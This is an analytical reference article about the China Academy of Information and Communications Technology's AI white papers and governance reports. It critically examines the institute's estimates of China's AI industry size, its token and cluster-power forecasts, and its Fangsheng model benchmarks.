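# The AI white papers, industry estimates and governance blue books of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

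## What CAICT is and what it publishes on AI

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which sets industrial policy for artificial intelligence. Since 2018 it has published white papers, research reports and "blue books" on where AI is going, how large China's AI industry is and how companies and governments should handle the risks. Its white papers and blue books are research reports rather than law or official government policy, although CAICT also helps draft documents that are law or policy.

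The institute began in telecommunications. Its profile at the mobile-industry association GSA gives 1957 as the founding year. According to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a Stanford University reference work on Chinese technology policy, people in the industry still sometimes used its older name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. In AI, as in mobile networks, it writes a standard, builds a test and certifies products against it.

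### Four jobs in one institute

CAICT works on policy as well as research. In its 2021 brochure for clients, *产品服务导册*, it says it has played a leading role in drafting 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level documents since 2013. For AI, it names the State Council's development plan and MIIT's three-year action plan. DigiChina adds that CAICT experts contributed to legislation such as the Cybersecurity Law and sit on working groups of TC260, the national committee for information security standards.

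CAICT has tested other organisations' AI systems since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes. It houses an MIIT "key laboratory" for this work. Its current test system for large models (the Chinese term for large pre-trained models, including language models) is Fangsheng (方升), named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. CAICT also writes standards in this field. Its research report on the AI industry in 2025, *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), counts an international standard for benchmarking large models as part of the Fangsheng system.

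CAICT also set up and leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which had more than 500 members by 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. CAICT uses the alliance to run tests and collect voluntary commitments. In December 2024 it issued a set of AI safety commitments through the alliance. Twenty-two companies had signed by the time of the industry report, and 18 companies disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments. In June 2026 the alliance began preparing a working group on token services, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering centre, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. Tokens are the units of text or other data that a model processes, and they are counted to measure how much people use it. CAICT leads the preparations, and the organisations involved include Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business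 and the three big telecom operators.

This work gives CAICT data for its publications. For the 2025 industry report, it monitored 11 platforms that offer the model DeepSeek-R1 and found that the average share of successful calls rose from 87.01% in February to 99.36% in September. It also drew on its own assessments of training data at several centrally owned state enterprises, where it found duplicated content, missing detail and material unrelated to the business. An outside analyst could reproduce the platform monitoring with some effort, but could hardly reproduce the assessments.

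It also gives CAICT a stake in the results. The institute answers to the ministry responsible for growing the industry, and its reports describe the progress of plans it helped with. It offers governments and companies AI testing, standards work, policy research and industrial planning, so the firms in its reports are also potential customers. Several experts quoted in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* think commercial motives are an important reason firms take the tests, since a good score helps sell the product. When CAICT published the first round of its safety benchmark in 2024, covering eight models, it gave the scores without saying which model received which, which protected the participants but made the results hard to check.

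CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), is a smaller example. In the preface, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and others for guidance and support. It later presents practices at Tencent, Alibaba and China Mobile as examples for the rest of the industry. This is normal for an industry body, and the practices may well be good, but these passages are better read as companies' accounts of themselves, selected by CAICT, than as an audit.

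None of this shows that CAICT distorts its figures, and some of its findings are unflattering to China. In its 2025 industry report, CAICT writes that China's leading language models match foreign ones on basic abilities but clearly trail them in reasoning, and that Chinese AI investment in the first half of 2025 was $3.67 billion, compared with $38.1 billion in the United States. The institute's interests are more likely to affect what it chooses to count and what it forecasts, since a ministry's research arm has little reason to dwell on how the ministry's plan might fail.

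### The publications

CAICT's AI publications fall into three overlapping groups. Reports on large models usually include something on governance, and the general reports cover a little of everything.

**General reports on AI and the AI industry**

- 2018: a white paper on AI development in two volumes, one on technology and one on industrial applications. The second is CAICT and AIIA's *人工智能发展白皮书 产业应用篇(2018年)* (2018), from December.
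- 2018: a blue book on the world AI industry, CAICT's *2018 世界人工智能产业发展蓝皮书* (2018), which pairs CAICT's text with research from the American consultancy Gartner. A notice inside states that Gartner does not endorse CAICT's products or strategy.
- April 2022: CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*.
- 2024: a report on AI development.
- January 2026: the research report on the AI industry in 2025.

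CAICT also publishes papers on single technologies or sectors. They include CAICT and AIIA's *手机人工智能技术与应用白皮书(2019年)* (2019), a June 2019 paper on AI in mobile phones, and a February 2022 white paper on AI frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models. In March 2026 one of the academy's institutes published a report on AI in manufacturing, CAICT's *工业智能创新发展报告(2026年)* (2026).

**Papers on generative AI and large models**

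- 2022: a white paper on AI-generated content, which CAICT wrote before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November of that year. CSIS's *Original Source* page on CAICT, from the Washington think tank of that name, carries a translated excerpt.
- Mid-2024: a report on benchmarks for large models, which sets out the Fangsheng system.
- 2024: a "roadmap" for companies that want to put large models to use.

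**Governance papers**

- July 2021: a white paper on trustworthy AI, CAICT's term for AI that is reliable, explainable, fair, privacy-protecting and accountable. CAICT wrote it with JD Explore Academy, a think tank that belongs to the e-commerce company JD.
- 2022: an AI safety framework.
- November 2023: a blue book on the governance of large models.
- December 2023: a white paper on global digital governance, with sections on AI.
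- 2024: a blue book on AI governance and a separate report on managing AI risks.
- January 2026: the report on AI safety governance.

The governance family goes back further than this list. By October 2018 DigiChina could already mention CAICT white papers on AI safety and ethics.

The general series skips some years, going from 2018 to 2022 and then to 2024, with topical papers in between. The titles also change, from "development white paper" in 2018 to "white paper" in 2022, "development report" in 2024 and "industry development research report" for 2025. The year in a title does not always match the year of publication. The 2022 white paper came out in April 2022, but the industry and safety reports "for 2025" both came out in January 2026. The safety report has two titles on its cover, one with "blue book" and one with "research report".

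CAICT's forecasts are hard to check because its successive reports have different chapters and emphases, and a claim in one often has no counterpart in the next. Errors are easier to find when a statistical office publishes the same table every year.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute, also under MIIT, publishes its own white papers on AI standards, including ones in 2018 and 2021. These are easy to mistake for CAICT's.

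### Who reads them

CAICT addresses the reports to "the industry", and Chinese officials and companies are the obvious audience because many of them use its other services. The headline numbers reach a wider audience. In August 2026, the state news agency Xinhua reported CAICT's estimate that the Chinese AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (*China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct*, 2026).

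Foreign policy institutes regularly read CAICT's papers, and the most thorough is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's (2023) list of its most noteworthy translations of Chinese white papers on the AI industry included seven documents, three of them from CAICT and all translated in full. The trustworthy AI paper appeared in Chinese on July 9, 2021 and in English on August 25. The general white paper appeared in Chinese on April 12, 2022 and in English on June 6. The English version of the paper on frameworks came more than 15 months after the original. Others translate selectively. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter *ChinAI*, for example, carried part of the 2023 blue book on large models within weeks of its release.

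DigiChina treats the white papers as evidence of how CAICT and MIIT see a technology, and as attempts by MIIT to claim a role in fields where other parts of the Chinese state also have ambitions. On this reading, a paper can be informative about policy even if its forecasts turn out wrong, and a topic may be prominent in a CAICT report because the ministry wants to lead on it.

### How a report is built, and what kind of projection it makes

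The 2022 white paper set the pattern. In the preface, CAICT says the paper covers policy, technology, applications and governance. It then names three directions that will guide the next stage, which are technical innovation, engineering (making AI usable at scale) and trustworthiness. CAICT presents these as areas where progress should happen, without predicting how much or when.

The 2025 report is longer and ordered differently, but it is recognisably the same kind of document. It runs to 67 pages and begins with the size of the industry, followed by 26 pages on technology. It then covers applications, followed by open-source software, standards, investment and benchmarks, and then safety governance and international cooperation. Policy no longer has its own chapter and is covered in the others. The report ends with an outlook of less than two pages.

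Almost all of the report describes the recent past. When CAICT discusses the future, it describes one expected course, using the words "will" (将) and "is expected to" (有望). It expects models to develop towards more efficient reasoning and fewer hallucinations (confident false statements), and open computing systems to become more closely connected. The preface distinguishes the short term from the medium and long term, but gives no years for either.

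CAICT's prediction of "fewer hallucinations" is close to unfalsifiable because it gives no amount or date. The safety report of the same month puts the rate of hallucinated output above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. With that baseline, CAICT could have predicted that the rate would fall below a specific figure by the end of 2027, which readers could then have checked.

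There are exceptions, mostly short-range and about quantities. The most specific concerns the electrical power of the world's largest AI computing clusters, which CAICT expects to multiply by about 4.2 each year for three years, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.3. Over three years, that compounds to roughly 74-fold growth, with a wide range of 30-fold to almost 150-fold. No other forecast in the report has a confidence interval. Two other figures are barely forecasts, because in January 2026 CAICT still "expected" the industry's size and the number of tokens processed on public clouds to reach certain levels in 2025, which was already over. In its March 2026 manufacturing report, CAICT expects factories' AI systems to combine models, digital twins (working simulations of equipment) and agents within three to five years.

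CAICT's outlook does not consider alternative scenarios, such as tighter chip supplies or companies finding that the models do not pay for themselves. The 2025 report comes closest in its chapter on international cooperation, which says that the future of global AI governance depends on whether the major powers can build an inclusive system together, but it does not describe what would happen if they failed. The reports express doubt mainly as a courtesy, in prefaces that apologise for limited time and knowledge and invite corrections. One line in the outlook goes slightly further, saying that the road to general AI may pass through several uncertain "singularities", but CAICT does not explain what those would be or how likely any of them is.

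## Estimates of the size of China's AI industry

CAICT's most quoted AI statistic is the size of China's core AI industry (人工智能核心产业), meaning the firms and revenue that count as AI proper rather than the wider economy that uses AI. By CAICT's figures, this industry grew from about 300 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $170 billion) in 2025. Fast growth is plausible, but the levels are much less certain, because the yearly figures do not form a consistent series and China had no standard definition of the industry while CAICT was producing most of them.

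### The yearly figures

CAICT and MIIT release the figures one at a time, in reports, speeches and news stories, usually without earlier years for comparison. Xinhua (2021) reported CAICT's figure for 2020. Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022) reports that MIIT minister Xiao Yaqing told a conference in Tianjin in June 2022 that the industry had passed 400 billion yuan. Xinhua's *Burgeoning AI industry adds new impetus to Chinese economy* (2023) gives CAICT's figure for 2022. 央视网's *我国人工智能企业数量超4400家 算力总规模全球第二* (2024) gives MIIT's figure of 500 billion yuan, which later writers often assign to 2023.

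The figure for 2024 comes from Global Times' *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reports the forecast for 2025, and Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports the result, as given by a later minister, Li Lecheng.

| Year | Core industry (billion yuan) | Growth | AI firms | Published by | Reported by |
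|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 303.1 | 15.1% | – | CAICT, January 2021 | Xinhua |
| Not stated | over 400 | – | over 3,000 | MIIT, June 2022 | Global Times |
| 2022 | 508 | 18% | – | CAICT, by February 2023 | Xinhua |
| Often given as 2023 | 500 | – | over 4,400 | MIIT, January 2024 | 央视网 |
| 2024 | over 900 | 24% | – | CAICT, by December 2025 | Global Times |
| 2025, forecast | over 1,200 | – | – | CAICT, December 2025 | Xinhua |
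| 2025, forecast | over 1,200 | – | over 6,000 | CAICT, January 2026 | CAICT |
| 2025 | over 1,200 | – | over 6,200 | MIIT, March 2026 | Xinhua |
| 2025, estimate | over 1,200 | 40% | over 6,600 (June 2026) | CAICT, August 2026 | Xinhua |

The table has no CAICT figure for 2019, 2021 or 2023. Dividing the following year's total by one plus its growth rate gives about 263 billion yuan for 2019, 431 billion for 2021 and 726 billion for 2023. The 2021 result is consistent with the minister's mid-2022 figure of "over 400 billion" yuan.

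In order, though, these totals imply growth of 15% in 2020, 42% in 2021, 18% in 2022, 43% in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Growth is modest in 2020, 2022 and 2024, when the rate is the one CAICT published, and above 40% in 2021 and 2023, when it is calculated from totals in two different releases. The industry may have grown this unevenly, but the same pattern would appear if CAICT raised its estimate of the previous year each time it published a new one, perhaps because it had found more firms. Statistical offices often make such revisions, but they also publish the revised series.

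### Three figures for 2023

The problem is clearest in 2023. MIIT's 500 billion yuan cannot be a full-year figure, because a vice-minister, Xu Xiaolan, had already used it on July 6 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (王, 2023, *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*). It looks like CAICT's 508 billion yuan for 2022, rounded down.

In June 2024, China Daily (2024) published a second figure, from a report released at an expo in Tianjin. The report put the core industry at 578.4 billion yuan in 2023, up 13.9%. That growth rate implies 508 billion for 2022, so the estimate was almost certainly based on CAICT's number. CAICT's later figures imply at least about 720 billion for 2023, roughly a quarter more. The gap is wider still if the 2024 total, given as "over 900 billion", was well above 900 billion, because a higher 2024 total implies a higher one for 2023.

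The figures may have jumped because they measure different things. China Banking News and Xinhua both described the 508 billion as "added value", which is what firms produce minus the inputs they buy from others, so it is smaller than revenue. For later years CAICT uses the looser word "scale" (规模), which often means revenue. If the reporters were right about 2022, part of the jump comes from the change in measure. But MIIT was calling its 500 billion "scale" by July 2023, so "added value" may have been careless wording.

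In its report on the industry in 2025, CAICT attributes the 2024 and 2025 figures to its own calculations but gives no method and mentions no change of method or scope. This does not establish a formal break in the series, but an unannounced revision seems the most likely explanation. Comparing the 500 billion for "2023" with the 900 billion for 2024 implies growth of 80%, more than three times the rate CAICT gave.

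### Testing the 40%

The figures for 2025 are easier to reconcile. A rise from 900 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan is growth of 33%, while CAICT's August 2026 estimate gives 40%. Growth of 40% from 900 billion would produce 1.26 trillion, which is consistent with "over 1.2 trillion". Alternatively, CAICT may have lowered its 2024 total to about 860 billion.

CAICT also published enough detail in August to check the 40% itself. Xinhua gave each segment's share of the 2025 industry and its growth over the year:

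| Segment | Share of 2025 total | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 55% | 22% |
| Foundational infrastructure | 38% | 59% |
| Models and frameworks | 7% | 189% |

Dividing a segment's share by one plus its growth rate gives its size in 2024 as a fraction of the 2025 total. Adding up the segments gives the whole of 2024 on the same scale, and the growth of the total follows:

total growth = 1 / Σ(share / (1 + growth)) − 1

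= 1 / (0.55/1.22 + 0.38/1.59 + 0.07/2.89) − 1

= 1 / 0.714 − 1 ≈ 40%

The numbers agree, so CAICT evidently compared 2024 and 2025 segment by segment on the same basis. This makes the 40% rate more trustworthy than any rate calculated from two separate releases. However, the numbers would also agree if CAICT had counted too much in both years, so this check cannot show whether the basis is right.

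By the same calculation, infrastructure accounted for about half of the industry's growth in 2025, applications for about 35%, and models and frameworks for 16%. Applications were still the largest segment, but they grew at roughly half the pace of the industry as a whole.

### What counts as AI

CAICT divides the industry into a foundational base, models and frameworks, and sector-specific applications. Its 2025 report does not list the products that belong in each. Applications make up more than half of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as an application.

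Wei Wei, an MIIT official, said in December 2026 that more than 100 million AI phones, AI computers and similar devices had shipped in the first half of the year (王, 孙 and 杜, 2026, *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元*). At an assumed price of 3,000 yuan each, those devices would be worth 300 billion yuan, a quarter of the whole industry's size in 2025. Counting only their AI software would give a small fraction of that.

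The Chinese consultancy iResearch (艾瑞咨询) defines the core industry more explicitly in *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022). The core consists of computer vision, speech, conversational AI, machine learning (including self-driving), knowledge graphs (structured databases of facts and how they relate), language processing and AI chips. iResearch counts other hardware, software and services that customers buy to use these in a separate "related" total. When a company buys a big-data platform, for example, iResearch counts only the machine-learning module as core.

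On that definition, the core industry was worth 199.8 billion yuan in 2021, less than half of the 431 billion that CAICT's figures imply. The industries iResearch counts as related were worth another 769.5 billion. CAICT's "core" probably includes some of what iResearch would call related, but nobody outside CAICT can tell which parts without a product list.

Other estimates vary even more. Another consultancy, iiMedia (艾媒咨询), put the core industry's size in 2019 at just over 51 billion yuan in its report *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告*. iResearch estimated 115.7 billion for the same year, and CAICT's figures imply 263 billion.

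City governments seem to define the industry more broadly still. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) gives more than 550 billion yuan for that city alone, which would be about 46% of a national total of 1.2 trillion. Beijing is aiming for more than 550 billion in 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). If both cities used CAICT's definition, little of the national total would be left for Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong, which CAICT also lists among the leading regions.

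Firm counts have the same weakness. The official count rose from over 3,000 in mid-2022 to over 6,600 in June 2026, which CAICT says is 15% of the world total. But Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021) reported that the association had already found 6,425 "AI-related" companies in China at the end of 2020. The official series also shows an unusually fast rise in late 2025. *数字中国发展报告（2023年）* (2024), the official review of digital development, counts over 4,500 core AI firms for 2023. *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), by the think tank CCID (赛迪智库), cites MIIT data showing over 5,300 by September 2025. CAICT counted over 6,000 three months later. The total therefore grew by about 800 in nearly two years, then by about 700 in one quarter. A rush of start-ups could explain the change, but so could an out-of-date September figure or looser criteria.

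In 2025 MIIT's committee on AI standards put "industry definition and measurement" first among ten priorities. It planned one standard on the industry's boundary and another on what qualifies as an AI firm. By August 2026 CAICT said it had led the drafting of both. Common definitions should make later figures easier to compare with one another, but may make them harder to compare with earlier ones.

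CAICT's wording has varied. Its August 2026 announcement, as quoted in IT之家's *中国信通院：2025 年我国人工智能产业规模超 1.2 万亿元，同比增长 40%* (2026), gave 1.2 trillion yuan for the "AI industry", while official figures in December 2026 gave the same amount for the "core AI industry". The two figures probably measure the same thing.

### The targets in the 2017 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017, which CAICT helped to draft, set targets for the core industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Its targets for related industries were 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan for the same years. The plan did not define what either category included for statistical purposes.

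| Year | Target for core industry (billion yuan) | CAICT | iResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 | 303.1 | 158.5 |
| 2025 | 400 | over 1,200 | 486.9 (forecast from January 2022) |
| 2030 | 1,000 | passed in 2025 | – |

By CAICT's count, China doubled the first target, reached the second about four years early and reached the third five years early. By iResearch's narrower count, China only just met the first target. In January 2022, iResearch forecast that China would exceed the second by about a fifth in 2025. That forecast predates ChatGPT, so the actual figure under iResearch's definition could well be higher. iResearch put related industries at 568.7 billion yuan in 2020, little more than half the plan's target for them.

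The threefold margin may reflect how the target was set as much as the size of the industry. The target may have been cautious, or it may have been based on a definition closer to iResearch's. Either way, the plan is a poor test of CAICT's measurements, because a wider definition makes any target easier to reach.

### The forecast for 2025

CAICT's forecast that China's AI industry would exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 appeared in the news on December 14, 2025, with 17 days of the year left. Economists would call this a nowcast, an estimate of the present made before the full data arrive. It is useful, but it provides very little evidence of whether CAICT can accurately forecast a year ahead.

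Even so, officials had apparently not settled on the number. On December 26, Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025) reported a figure of over 1 trillion yuan from a national industry conference. That is consistent with 1.2 trillion, but the less specific figure suggests some caution. By late January a vice-minister was using 1.2 trillion, according to China Daily (2026), and by March the minister had dropped the word "expected".

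CAICT then confirmed its own forecast in August, but no outside body had measured the same thing. The forecast's threshold also left plenty of room for error, since totals of 1.21 trillion and 1.29 trillion would both have met it.

iResearch took a bigger risk in January 2022, when it published a figure for every year to 2026 and ended at 605 billion yuan. Its forecast can fail, at least on its own definition. CAICT could do the same each January by giving a range for the year ahead and saying what it will count. At the start of December 2026, officials were still quoting "over 1.2 trillion" as the current size of the industry, eleven months after the year it describes.

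### What supports the figures

CAICT's testing work and industry alliance probably give it information about sales and usage that outsiders cannot see. In that respect, its estimates deserve more weight than a consultancy's guess.

Some other estimates are close to CAICT's. For 2020, the Shenzhen association estimated 325.1 billion yuan and growth of 16.7%, compared with CAICT's 303.1 billion and 15.1%. CCID's *人工智能大模型将赋能千行百业* (2024) cites a forecast by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan of a 799.3 billion yuan Chinese AI market in 2024, about 11% below CAICT's later estimate of at least 900 billion. These organisations may use overlapping data, and a "market" is not quite the same as an "industry", but CAICT is clearly not alone in using a broad definition.

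The evidence that the industry is growing is stronger still. Shanghai reported growth of more than 30% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the output of AI-related manufacturing, including chips and in-vehicle equipment, also grew by more than 30%, according to China Daily (2026). These increases would be unlikely if the AI industry were stagnant. The growth rate within a single CAICT release is probably a fair guide to how fast the things it counts are growing. CAICT's totals are accurate to perhaps the nearest few hundred billion yuan, and they are least reliable for comparisons between releases.

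### Investment in China and the United States

China's AI industry looks much smaller in CAICT's investment figures. AI ventures in the United States received $38.1 billion in the first half of 2025, up 43.6% on a year earlier and more than ten times the $3.67 billion invested in China. CAICT deals separately with large companies' spending on their own data centres, citing a Morgan Stanley forecast that 11 big cloud companies worldwide would spend $445 billion in 2025.

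Of the 738 disclosed Chinese deals by institutions, 539, or 73%, came from investors whose fund managers are not under state control. These investors' share of the money invested could be quite different.

Investment figures also depend on definitions. CAICT put investment in intelligent robots at about 2.5 billion yuan for the first half of 2025. In December it told an industry forum that embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines, had secured more than 40 billion yuan. Higher investment in the second half might explain some of the difference, but CAICT's embodied category also includes self-driving cars and drones. Even 40 billion yuan is under $6 billion, so no choice of category would bring Chinese investment near the American total.

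## Projections of AI technology and adoption

CAICT's technology outlooks have mostly been right about direction, less accurate about pace, and least accurate about what people would use AI for. The 2018 white papers came out before GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that started the race for very large models in 2020, so they contain little to compare with the present, and the useful comparisons begin in 2022.

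### Three directions and a growth rate

The three directions CAICT named in April 2022 (innovation, engineering and trustworthiness) are so broad that almost any outcome would fit them. The Chinese text, *人工智能白皮书（2022 年）* (2022), is more specific about very large models. CAICT wrote that training data and the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts in training) were growing 300-fold a year. It expected developers to keep increasing both in the short term. It also expected models to learn from more kinds of data, as they had already moved from text alone to text, images and speech.

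Models kept getting larger, but they could not keep growing 300-fold a year, which would have multiplied their size by 27 million in three years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and the Chinese models that CAICT singles out for their size in its report on the industry in 2025 have about a trillion, less than six times as many. American developers mostly keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so those may have grown more, though almost certainly not by a factor of millions. CAICT offered the 300-fold figure as a description of the recent trend and never said how long the trend would continue.

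On engineering, CAICT expected standard tools to replace the "small workshop" approach, in which a team builds a separate system for each customer. Two months earlier, its *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)* had called the software for building models "the operating systems for the intelligent economy era". In 2022 CAICT treated large models mainly as a matter of innovation, and mentioned only in passing that they could make AI easier to deploy. Much of the relief from custom work has since come from general models that companies rent over the internet. CAICT counts more than 100 Chinese platforms that sell this service. On the 11 it monitored, average output rose from 17.86 to 26.76 tokens a second between February and September 2025, and the wait for the first token fell from 3.07 seconds to 1.02.

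Two other expectations from April 2022 have held up less well. CAICT hoped that "knowledge computing", which builds databases of facts and rules into deep learning, would help AI move from perception to understanding. By January 2026, its account of how models learn no longer included the idea. CAICT also expected traditional industries to take a growing part in AI and perhaps lead it. Nearly four years later, it still described adoption as difficult and often shallow.

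### Generative AI before ChatGPT

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released, CAICT and JD Explore Academy published a white paper on AI-generated content, *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书 （2022 年）*. Its technical chapters have proved largely accurate. The two institutes explained that one language model, trained on unlabelled text, could do many jobs with little further training. They called models that combine text and images an important step towards general AI, and they expected AI to move from helping people make content to making it alone. They noted that costs were rising exponentially for small gains, and expected developers to look for more efficient designs. The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for such designs in early 2025.

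The chapters on uses are badly dated. CAICT and JD Explore Academy gave media, e-commerce, film and entertainment a section each, with many examples of virtual newsreaders, virtual sales hosts and digital pop idols, but covered education, finance, medicine and manufacturing in a single section. In their outlook, they named "digital humans" as the main product to watch and predicted that these would help build a metaverse that generates and updates itself.

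The chapters on uses and problems in CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper* treat text as a weak point. In English translation, they describe companies simply applying templates "to generate mechanistic filler", but the technical chapters praise GPT-style models for their writing. CAICT probably judged the science by research papers and the products by what Chinese companies were then selling. If so, it had the information it needed to make the right forecast but didn't connect it.

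The China Internet Network Information Center counted 230 million users of generative AI products in China by June 2024, or 16.4% of the population (reported in 张, 2024). In January 2026, CAICT listed text processing, role play, assistants, search, coding and marketing as the main uses of large models on public clouds. Together, these uses make up more than half of the calls. Role play is perhaps the use closest to digital humans, though much of it needs no face or body.

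CAICT and JD Explore Academy also repeated Gartner's forecasts that in 2025 AI would generate 10% of all data, up from less than 1%, and generative AI would discover more than 30% of drugs and materials. Their paper does not explain how to count either share, so nobody can properly check the forecasts. The second was always unlikely because drug development is slow.

### Changing views of large models, 2023 to 2026

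CAICT became more confident about large models over the next two years. In December 2023, it led 20 companies and institutes, including Huawei, Baidu and Siemens, in writing *工业大模型技术应用与发展报告1.0* (2023). The report described large models as able to learn and generate but still lacking full reasoning and cognition. A year later, the preface to CAICT's *人工智能发展报告（2024 年）* (2024) described AI as moving towards "the initial stage of general intelligence". It added that the scaling law still held, meaning models kept improving as developers added parameters, data and computing power. CAICT's 2024 roadmap for companies offered practical guidance more than forecasts, in four stages: diagnosing needs, building, applying and managing.

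Thirteen months after endorsing the scaling law, CAICT wrote that scaling was unlikely to bring a qualitative change in the short term. Its evidence is that Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Ant Group's Ling-1T all reached a trillion parameters without a leap like that of o1, the OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. This is thin support for a general claim, because all three models come from Chinese companies that were short of the best chips. The leap of o1 also involved another kind of scaling, since it uses much more computing power on each answer.

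CAICT also argues that developers no longer rely on training models on ever more data per parameter. It compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which had about 554 training tokens per parameter, with Qwen3-Max, which had about 36. But Qwen3-Max has about 31 times as many parameters, while its training data only doubled, from 18 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. The ratio would fall sharply in any such comparison between a small model and a very large one. CAICT concedes that the ratio depends on the type of model, but still interprets the fall as a sign that the industry has changed course.

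CAICT expects scaling to give way to an "era of experience", in which models learn by attempting tasks and observing the results. Until now they have learned mainly from fixed collections of human data. CAICT says the most widely used method is DeepSeek's GRPO, in which a model produces several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Newer versions let a model practise over many steps in a live environment, where it can call tools and correct its plan. CAICT considers learning without any outside reward an unsolved problem, and cites an experiment at Meta in which an agent turned its own past actions into training examples. It thinks such systems will also need long-term memory to reuse what worked before.

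### Electricity for the largest clusters

Although CAICT has doubts about scaling, it forecasts that the power of the largest clusters will grow 4.2-fold a year, compared with twofold a year since 2019. It attributes the building boom partly to demand for running models, which could continue even if larger training runs brought smaller gains. It does not explain how the growth forecast fits with its doubts.

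The forecast looks high compared with the projects in the same passage. CAICT equates OpenAI's planned 10 gigawatts of data centres with 4 to 5 million chips, or 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 230,000 chips in xAI's first Colossus cluster would draw roughly 0.5 gigawatts. Colossus 2, which began running in January 2026, is the first cluster of about 1 gigawatt. The table applies CAICT's growth rates to starting points of 0.5 and 1 gigawatt.

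| Growth per year | Over three years | From 0.5 GW | From 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (pace since 2019) | 8-fold | 4 GW | 8 GW |
| 3.1-fold (low end of forecast) | 30-fold | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| 4.2-fold (central forecast) | 74-fold | 37 GW | 74 GW |
| 5.3-fold (high end of forecast) | 149-fold | 74 GW | 149 GW |

The largest plan that CAICT mentions is OpenAI's 10 gigawatts. If OpenAI finished it within three years and all 10 gigawatts counted as one cluster, growth would be about 2.2-fold to 2.7-fold a year. That is faster than the earlier pace from either starting point, but below even the low end of the forecast. Companies may announce larger projects within the three years.

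Money and electricity are the obvious limits on cluster growth. CAICT cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that capital spending by 11 big cloud companies would rise by 56% in 2025. A single cluster can grow faster than the industry's budget while companies concentrate their spending, but probably not for long. CAICT calls energy the key bottleneck and cites Elon Musk's prediction that the United States would run short of generating capacity during 2026. CAICT's 90% confidence interval seems to describe uncertainty about the growth trend, with no sign that it allows for a power shortage.

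The projection can be checked soon, in January 2027. If Colossus 2 is the right starting point, the largest cluster should draw about 4 gigawatts by then, and at least 3.1 gigawatts.

### Tokens on public clouds

CAICT expected customers of China's public clouds to use 2,000 trillion tokens in 2025. It compared this with the market research firm IDC's figure of 114 trillion for 2024, an increase of about 17.5-fold. CAICT's count excluded tokens used in the cloud companies' own products.

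That exclusion matters because the forecast averages only 5.5 trillion tokens a day for the whole country, while CAICT cites 30 trillion a day in October 2025 for Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, alone. Use grew quickly during 2025, so October was well above the year's average, but growth can't plausibly explain a gap this wide. Most of Volcano Engine's tokens must have come from ByteDance's own apps, or the two counts differ in some way that CAICT does not mention. CAICT also compares the 30 trillion with Google's 42 trillion as evidence that China's largest providers are among the world's leaders. The comparison is fair only if both companies count their own products in the same way.

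The 17.5-fold increase has a similar weakness, because the 2024 figure comes from IDC and the 2025 figure from CAICT's own survey and forecast. The proper test would be IDC's full-year count for 2025, using the same definition as its 2024 figure. Even a perfect count would exaggerate the spread of AI, since a model that reasons at length can use many times more tokens on the same question. CAICT expects teams of agents and image and video generation to raise the total further. Some of the increase will therefore come from heavier use by existing customers.

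### Fangsheng and the gap with foreign models

Fangsheng, CAICT's test system, has four parts: a list of abilities to measure, methods for testing them, collections of test questions, and software that runs the tests. The current version, 3.0, covers language models, models that handle several kinds of data, agents, and AI in robots. CAICT sorts the abilities it tests by how good models are now and how fast they are improving:

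| | Improving fast | Improving slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong now | Basic reasoning, deep research, recognising scenes and actions | Following instructions, working in many languages |
| Weak now | Planning and decisions, handling objects with a robot | Learning independently, interacting with people |

This is more useful than a single score, and it suggests a modest forecast that planning and robotic handling should be the next abilities to become good. CAICT's headline result, that leading language models improved by 30% overall during 2025, is harder to interpret because the percentage depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. For models that also handle images, CAICT's wording is unclear about whether understanding improved by more than 50% or passed a score of 50%.

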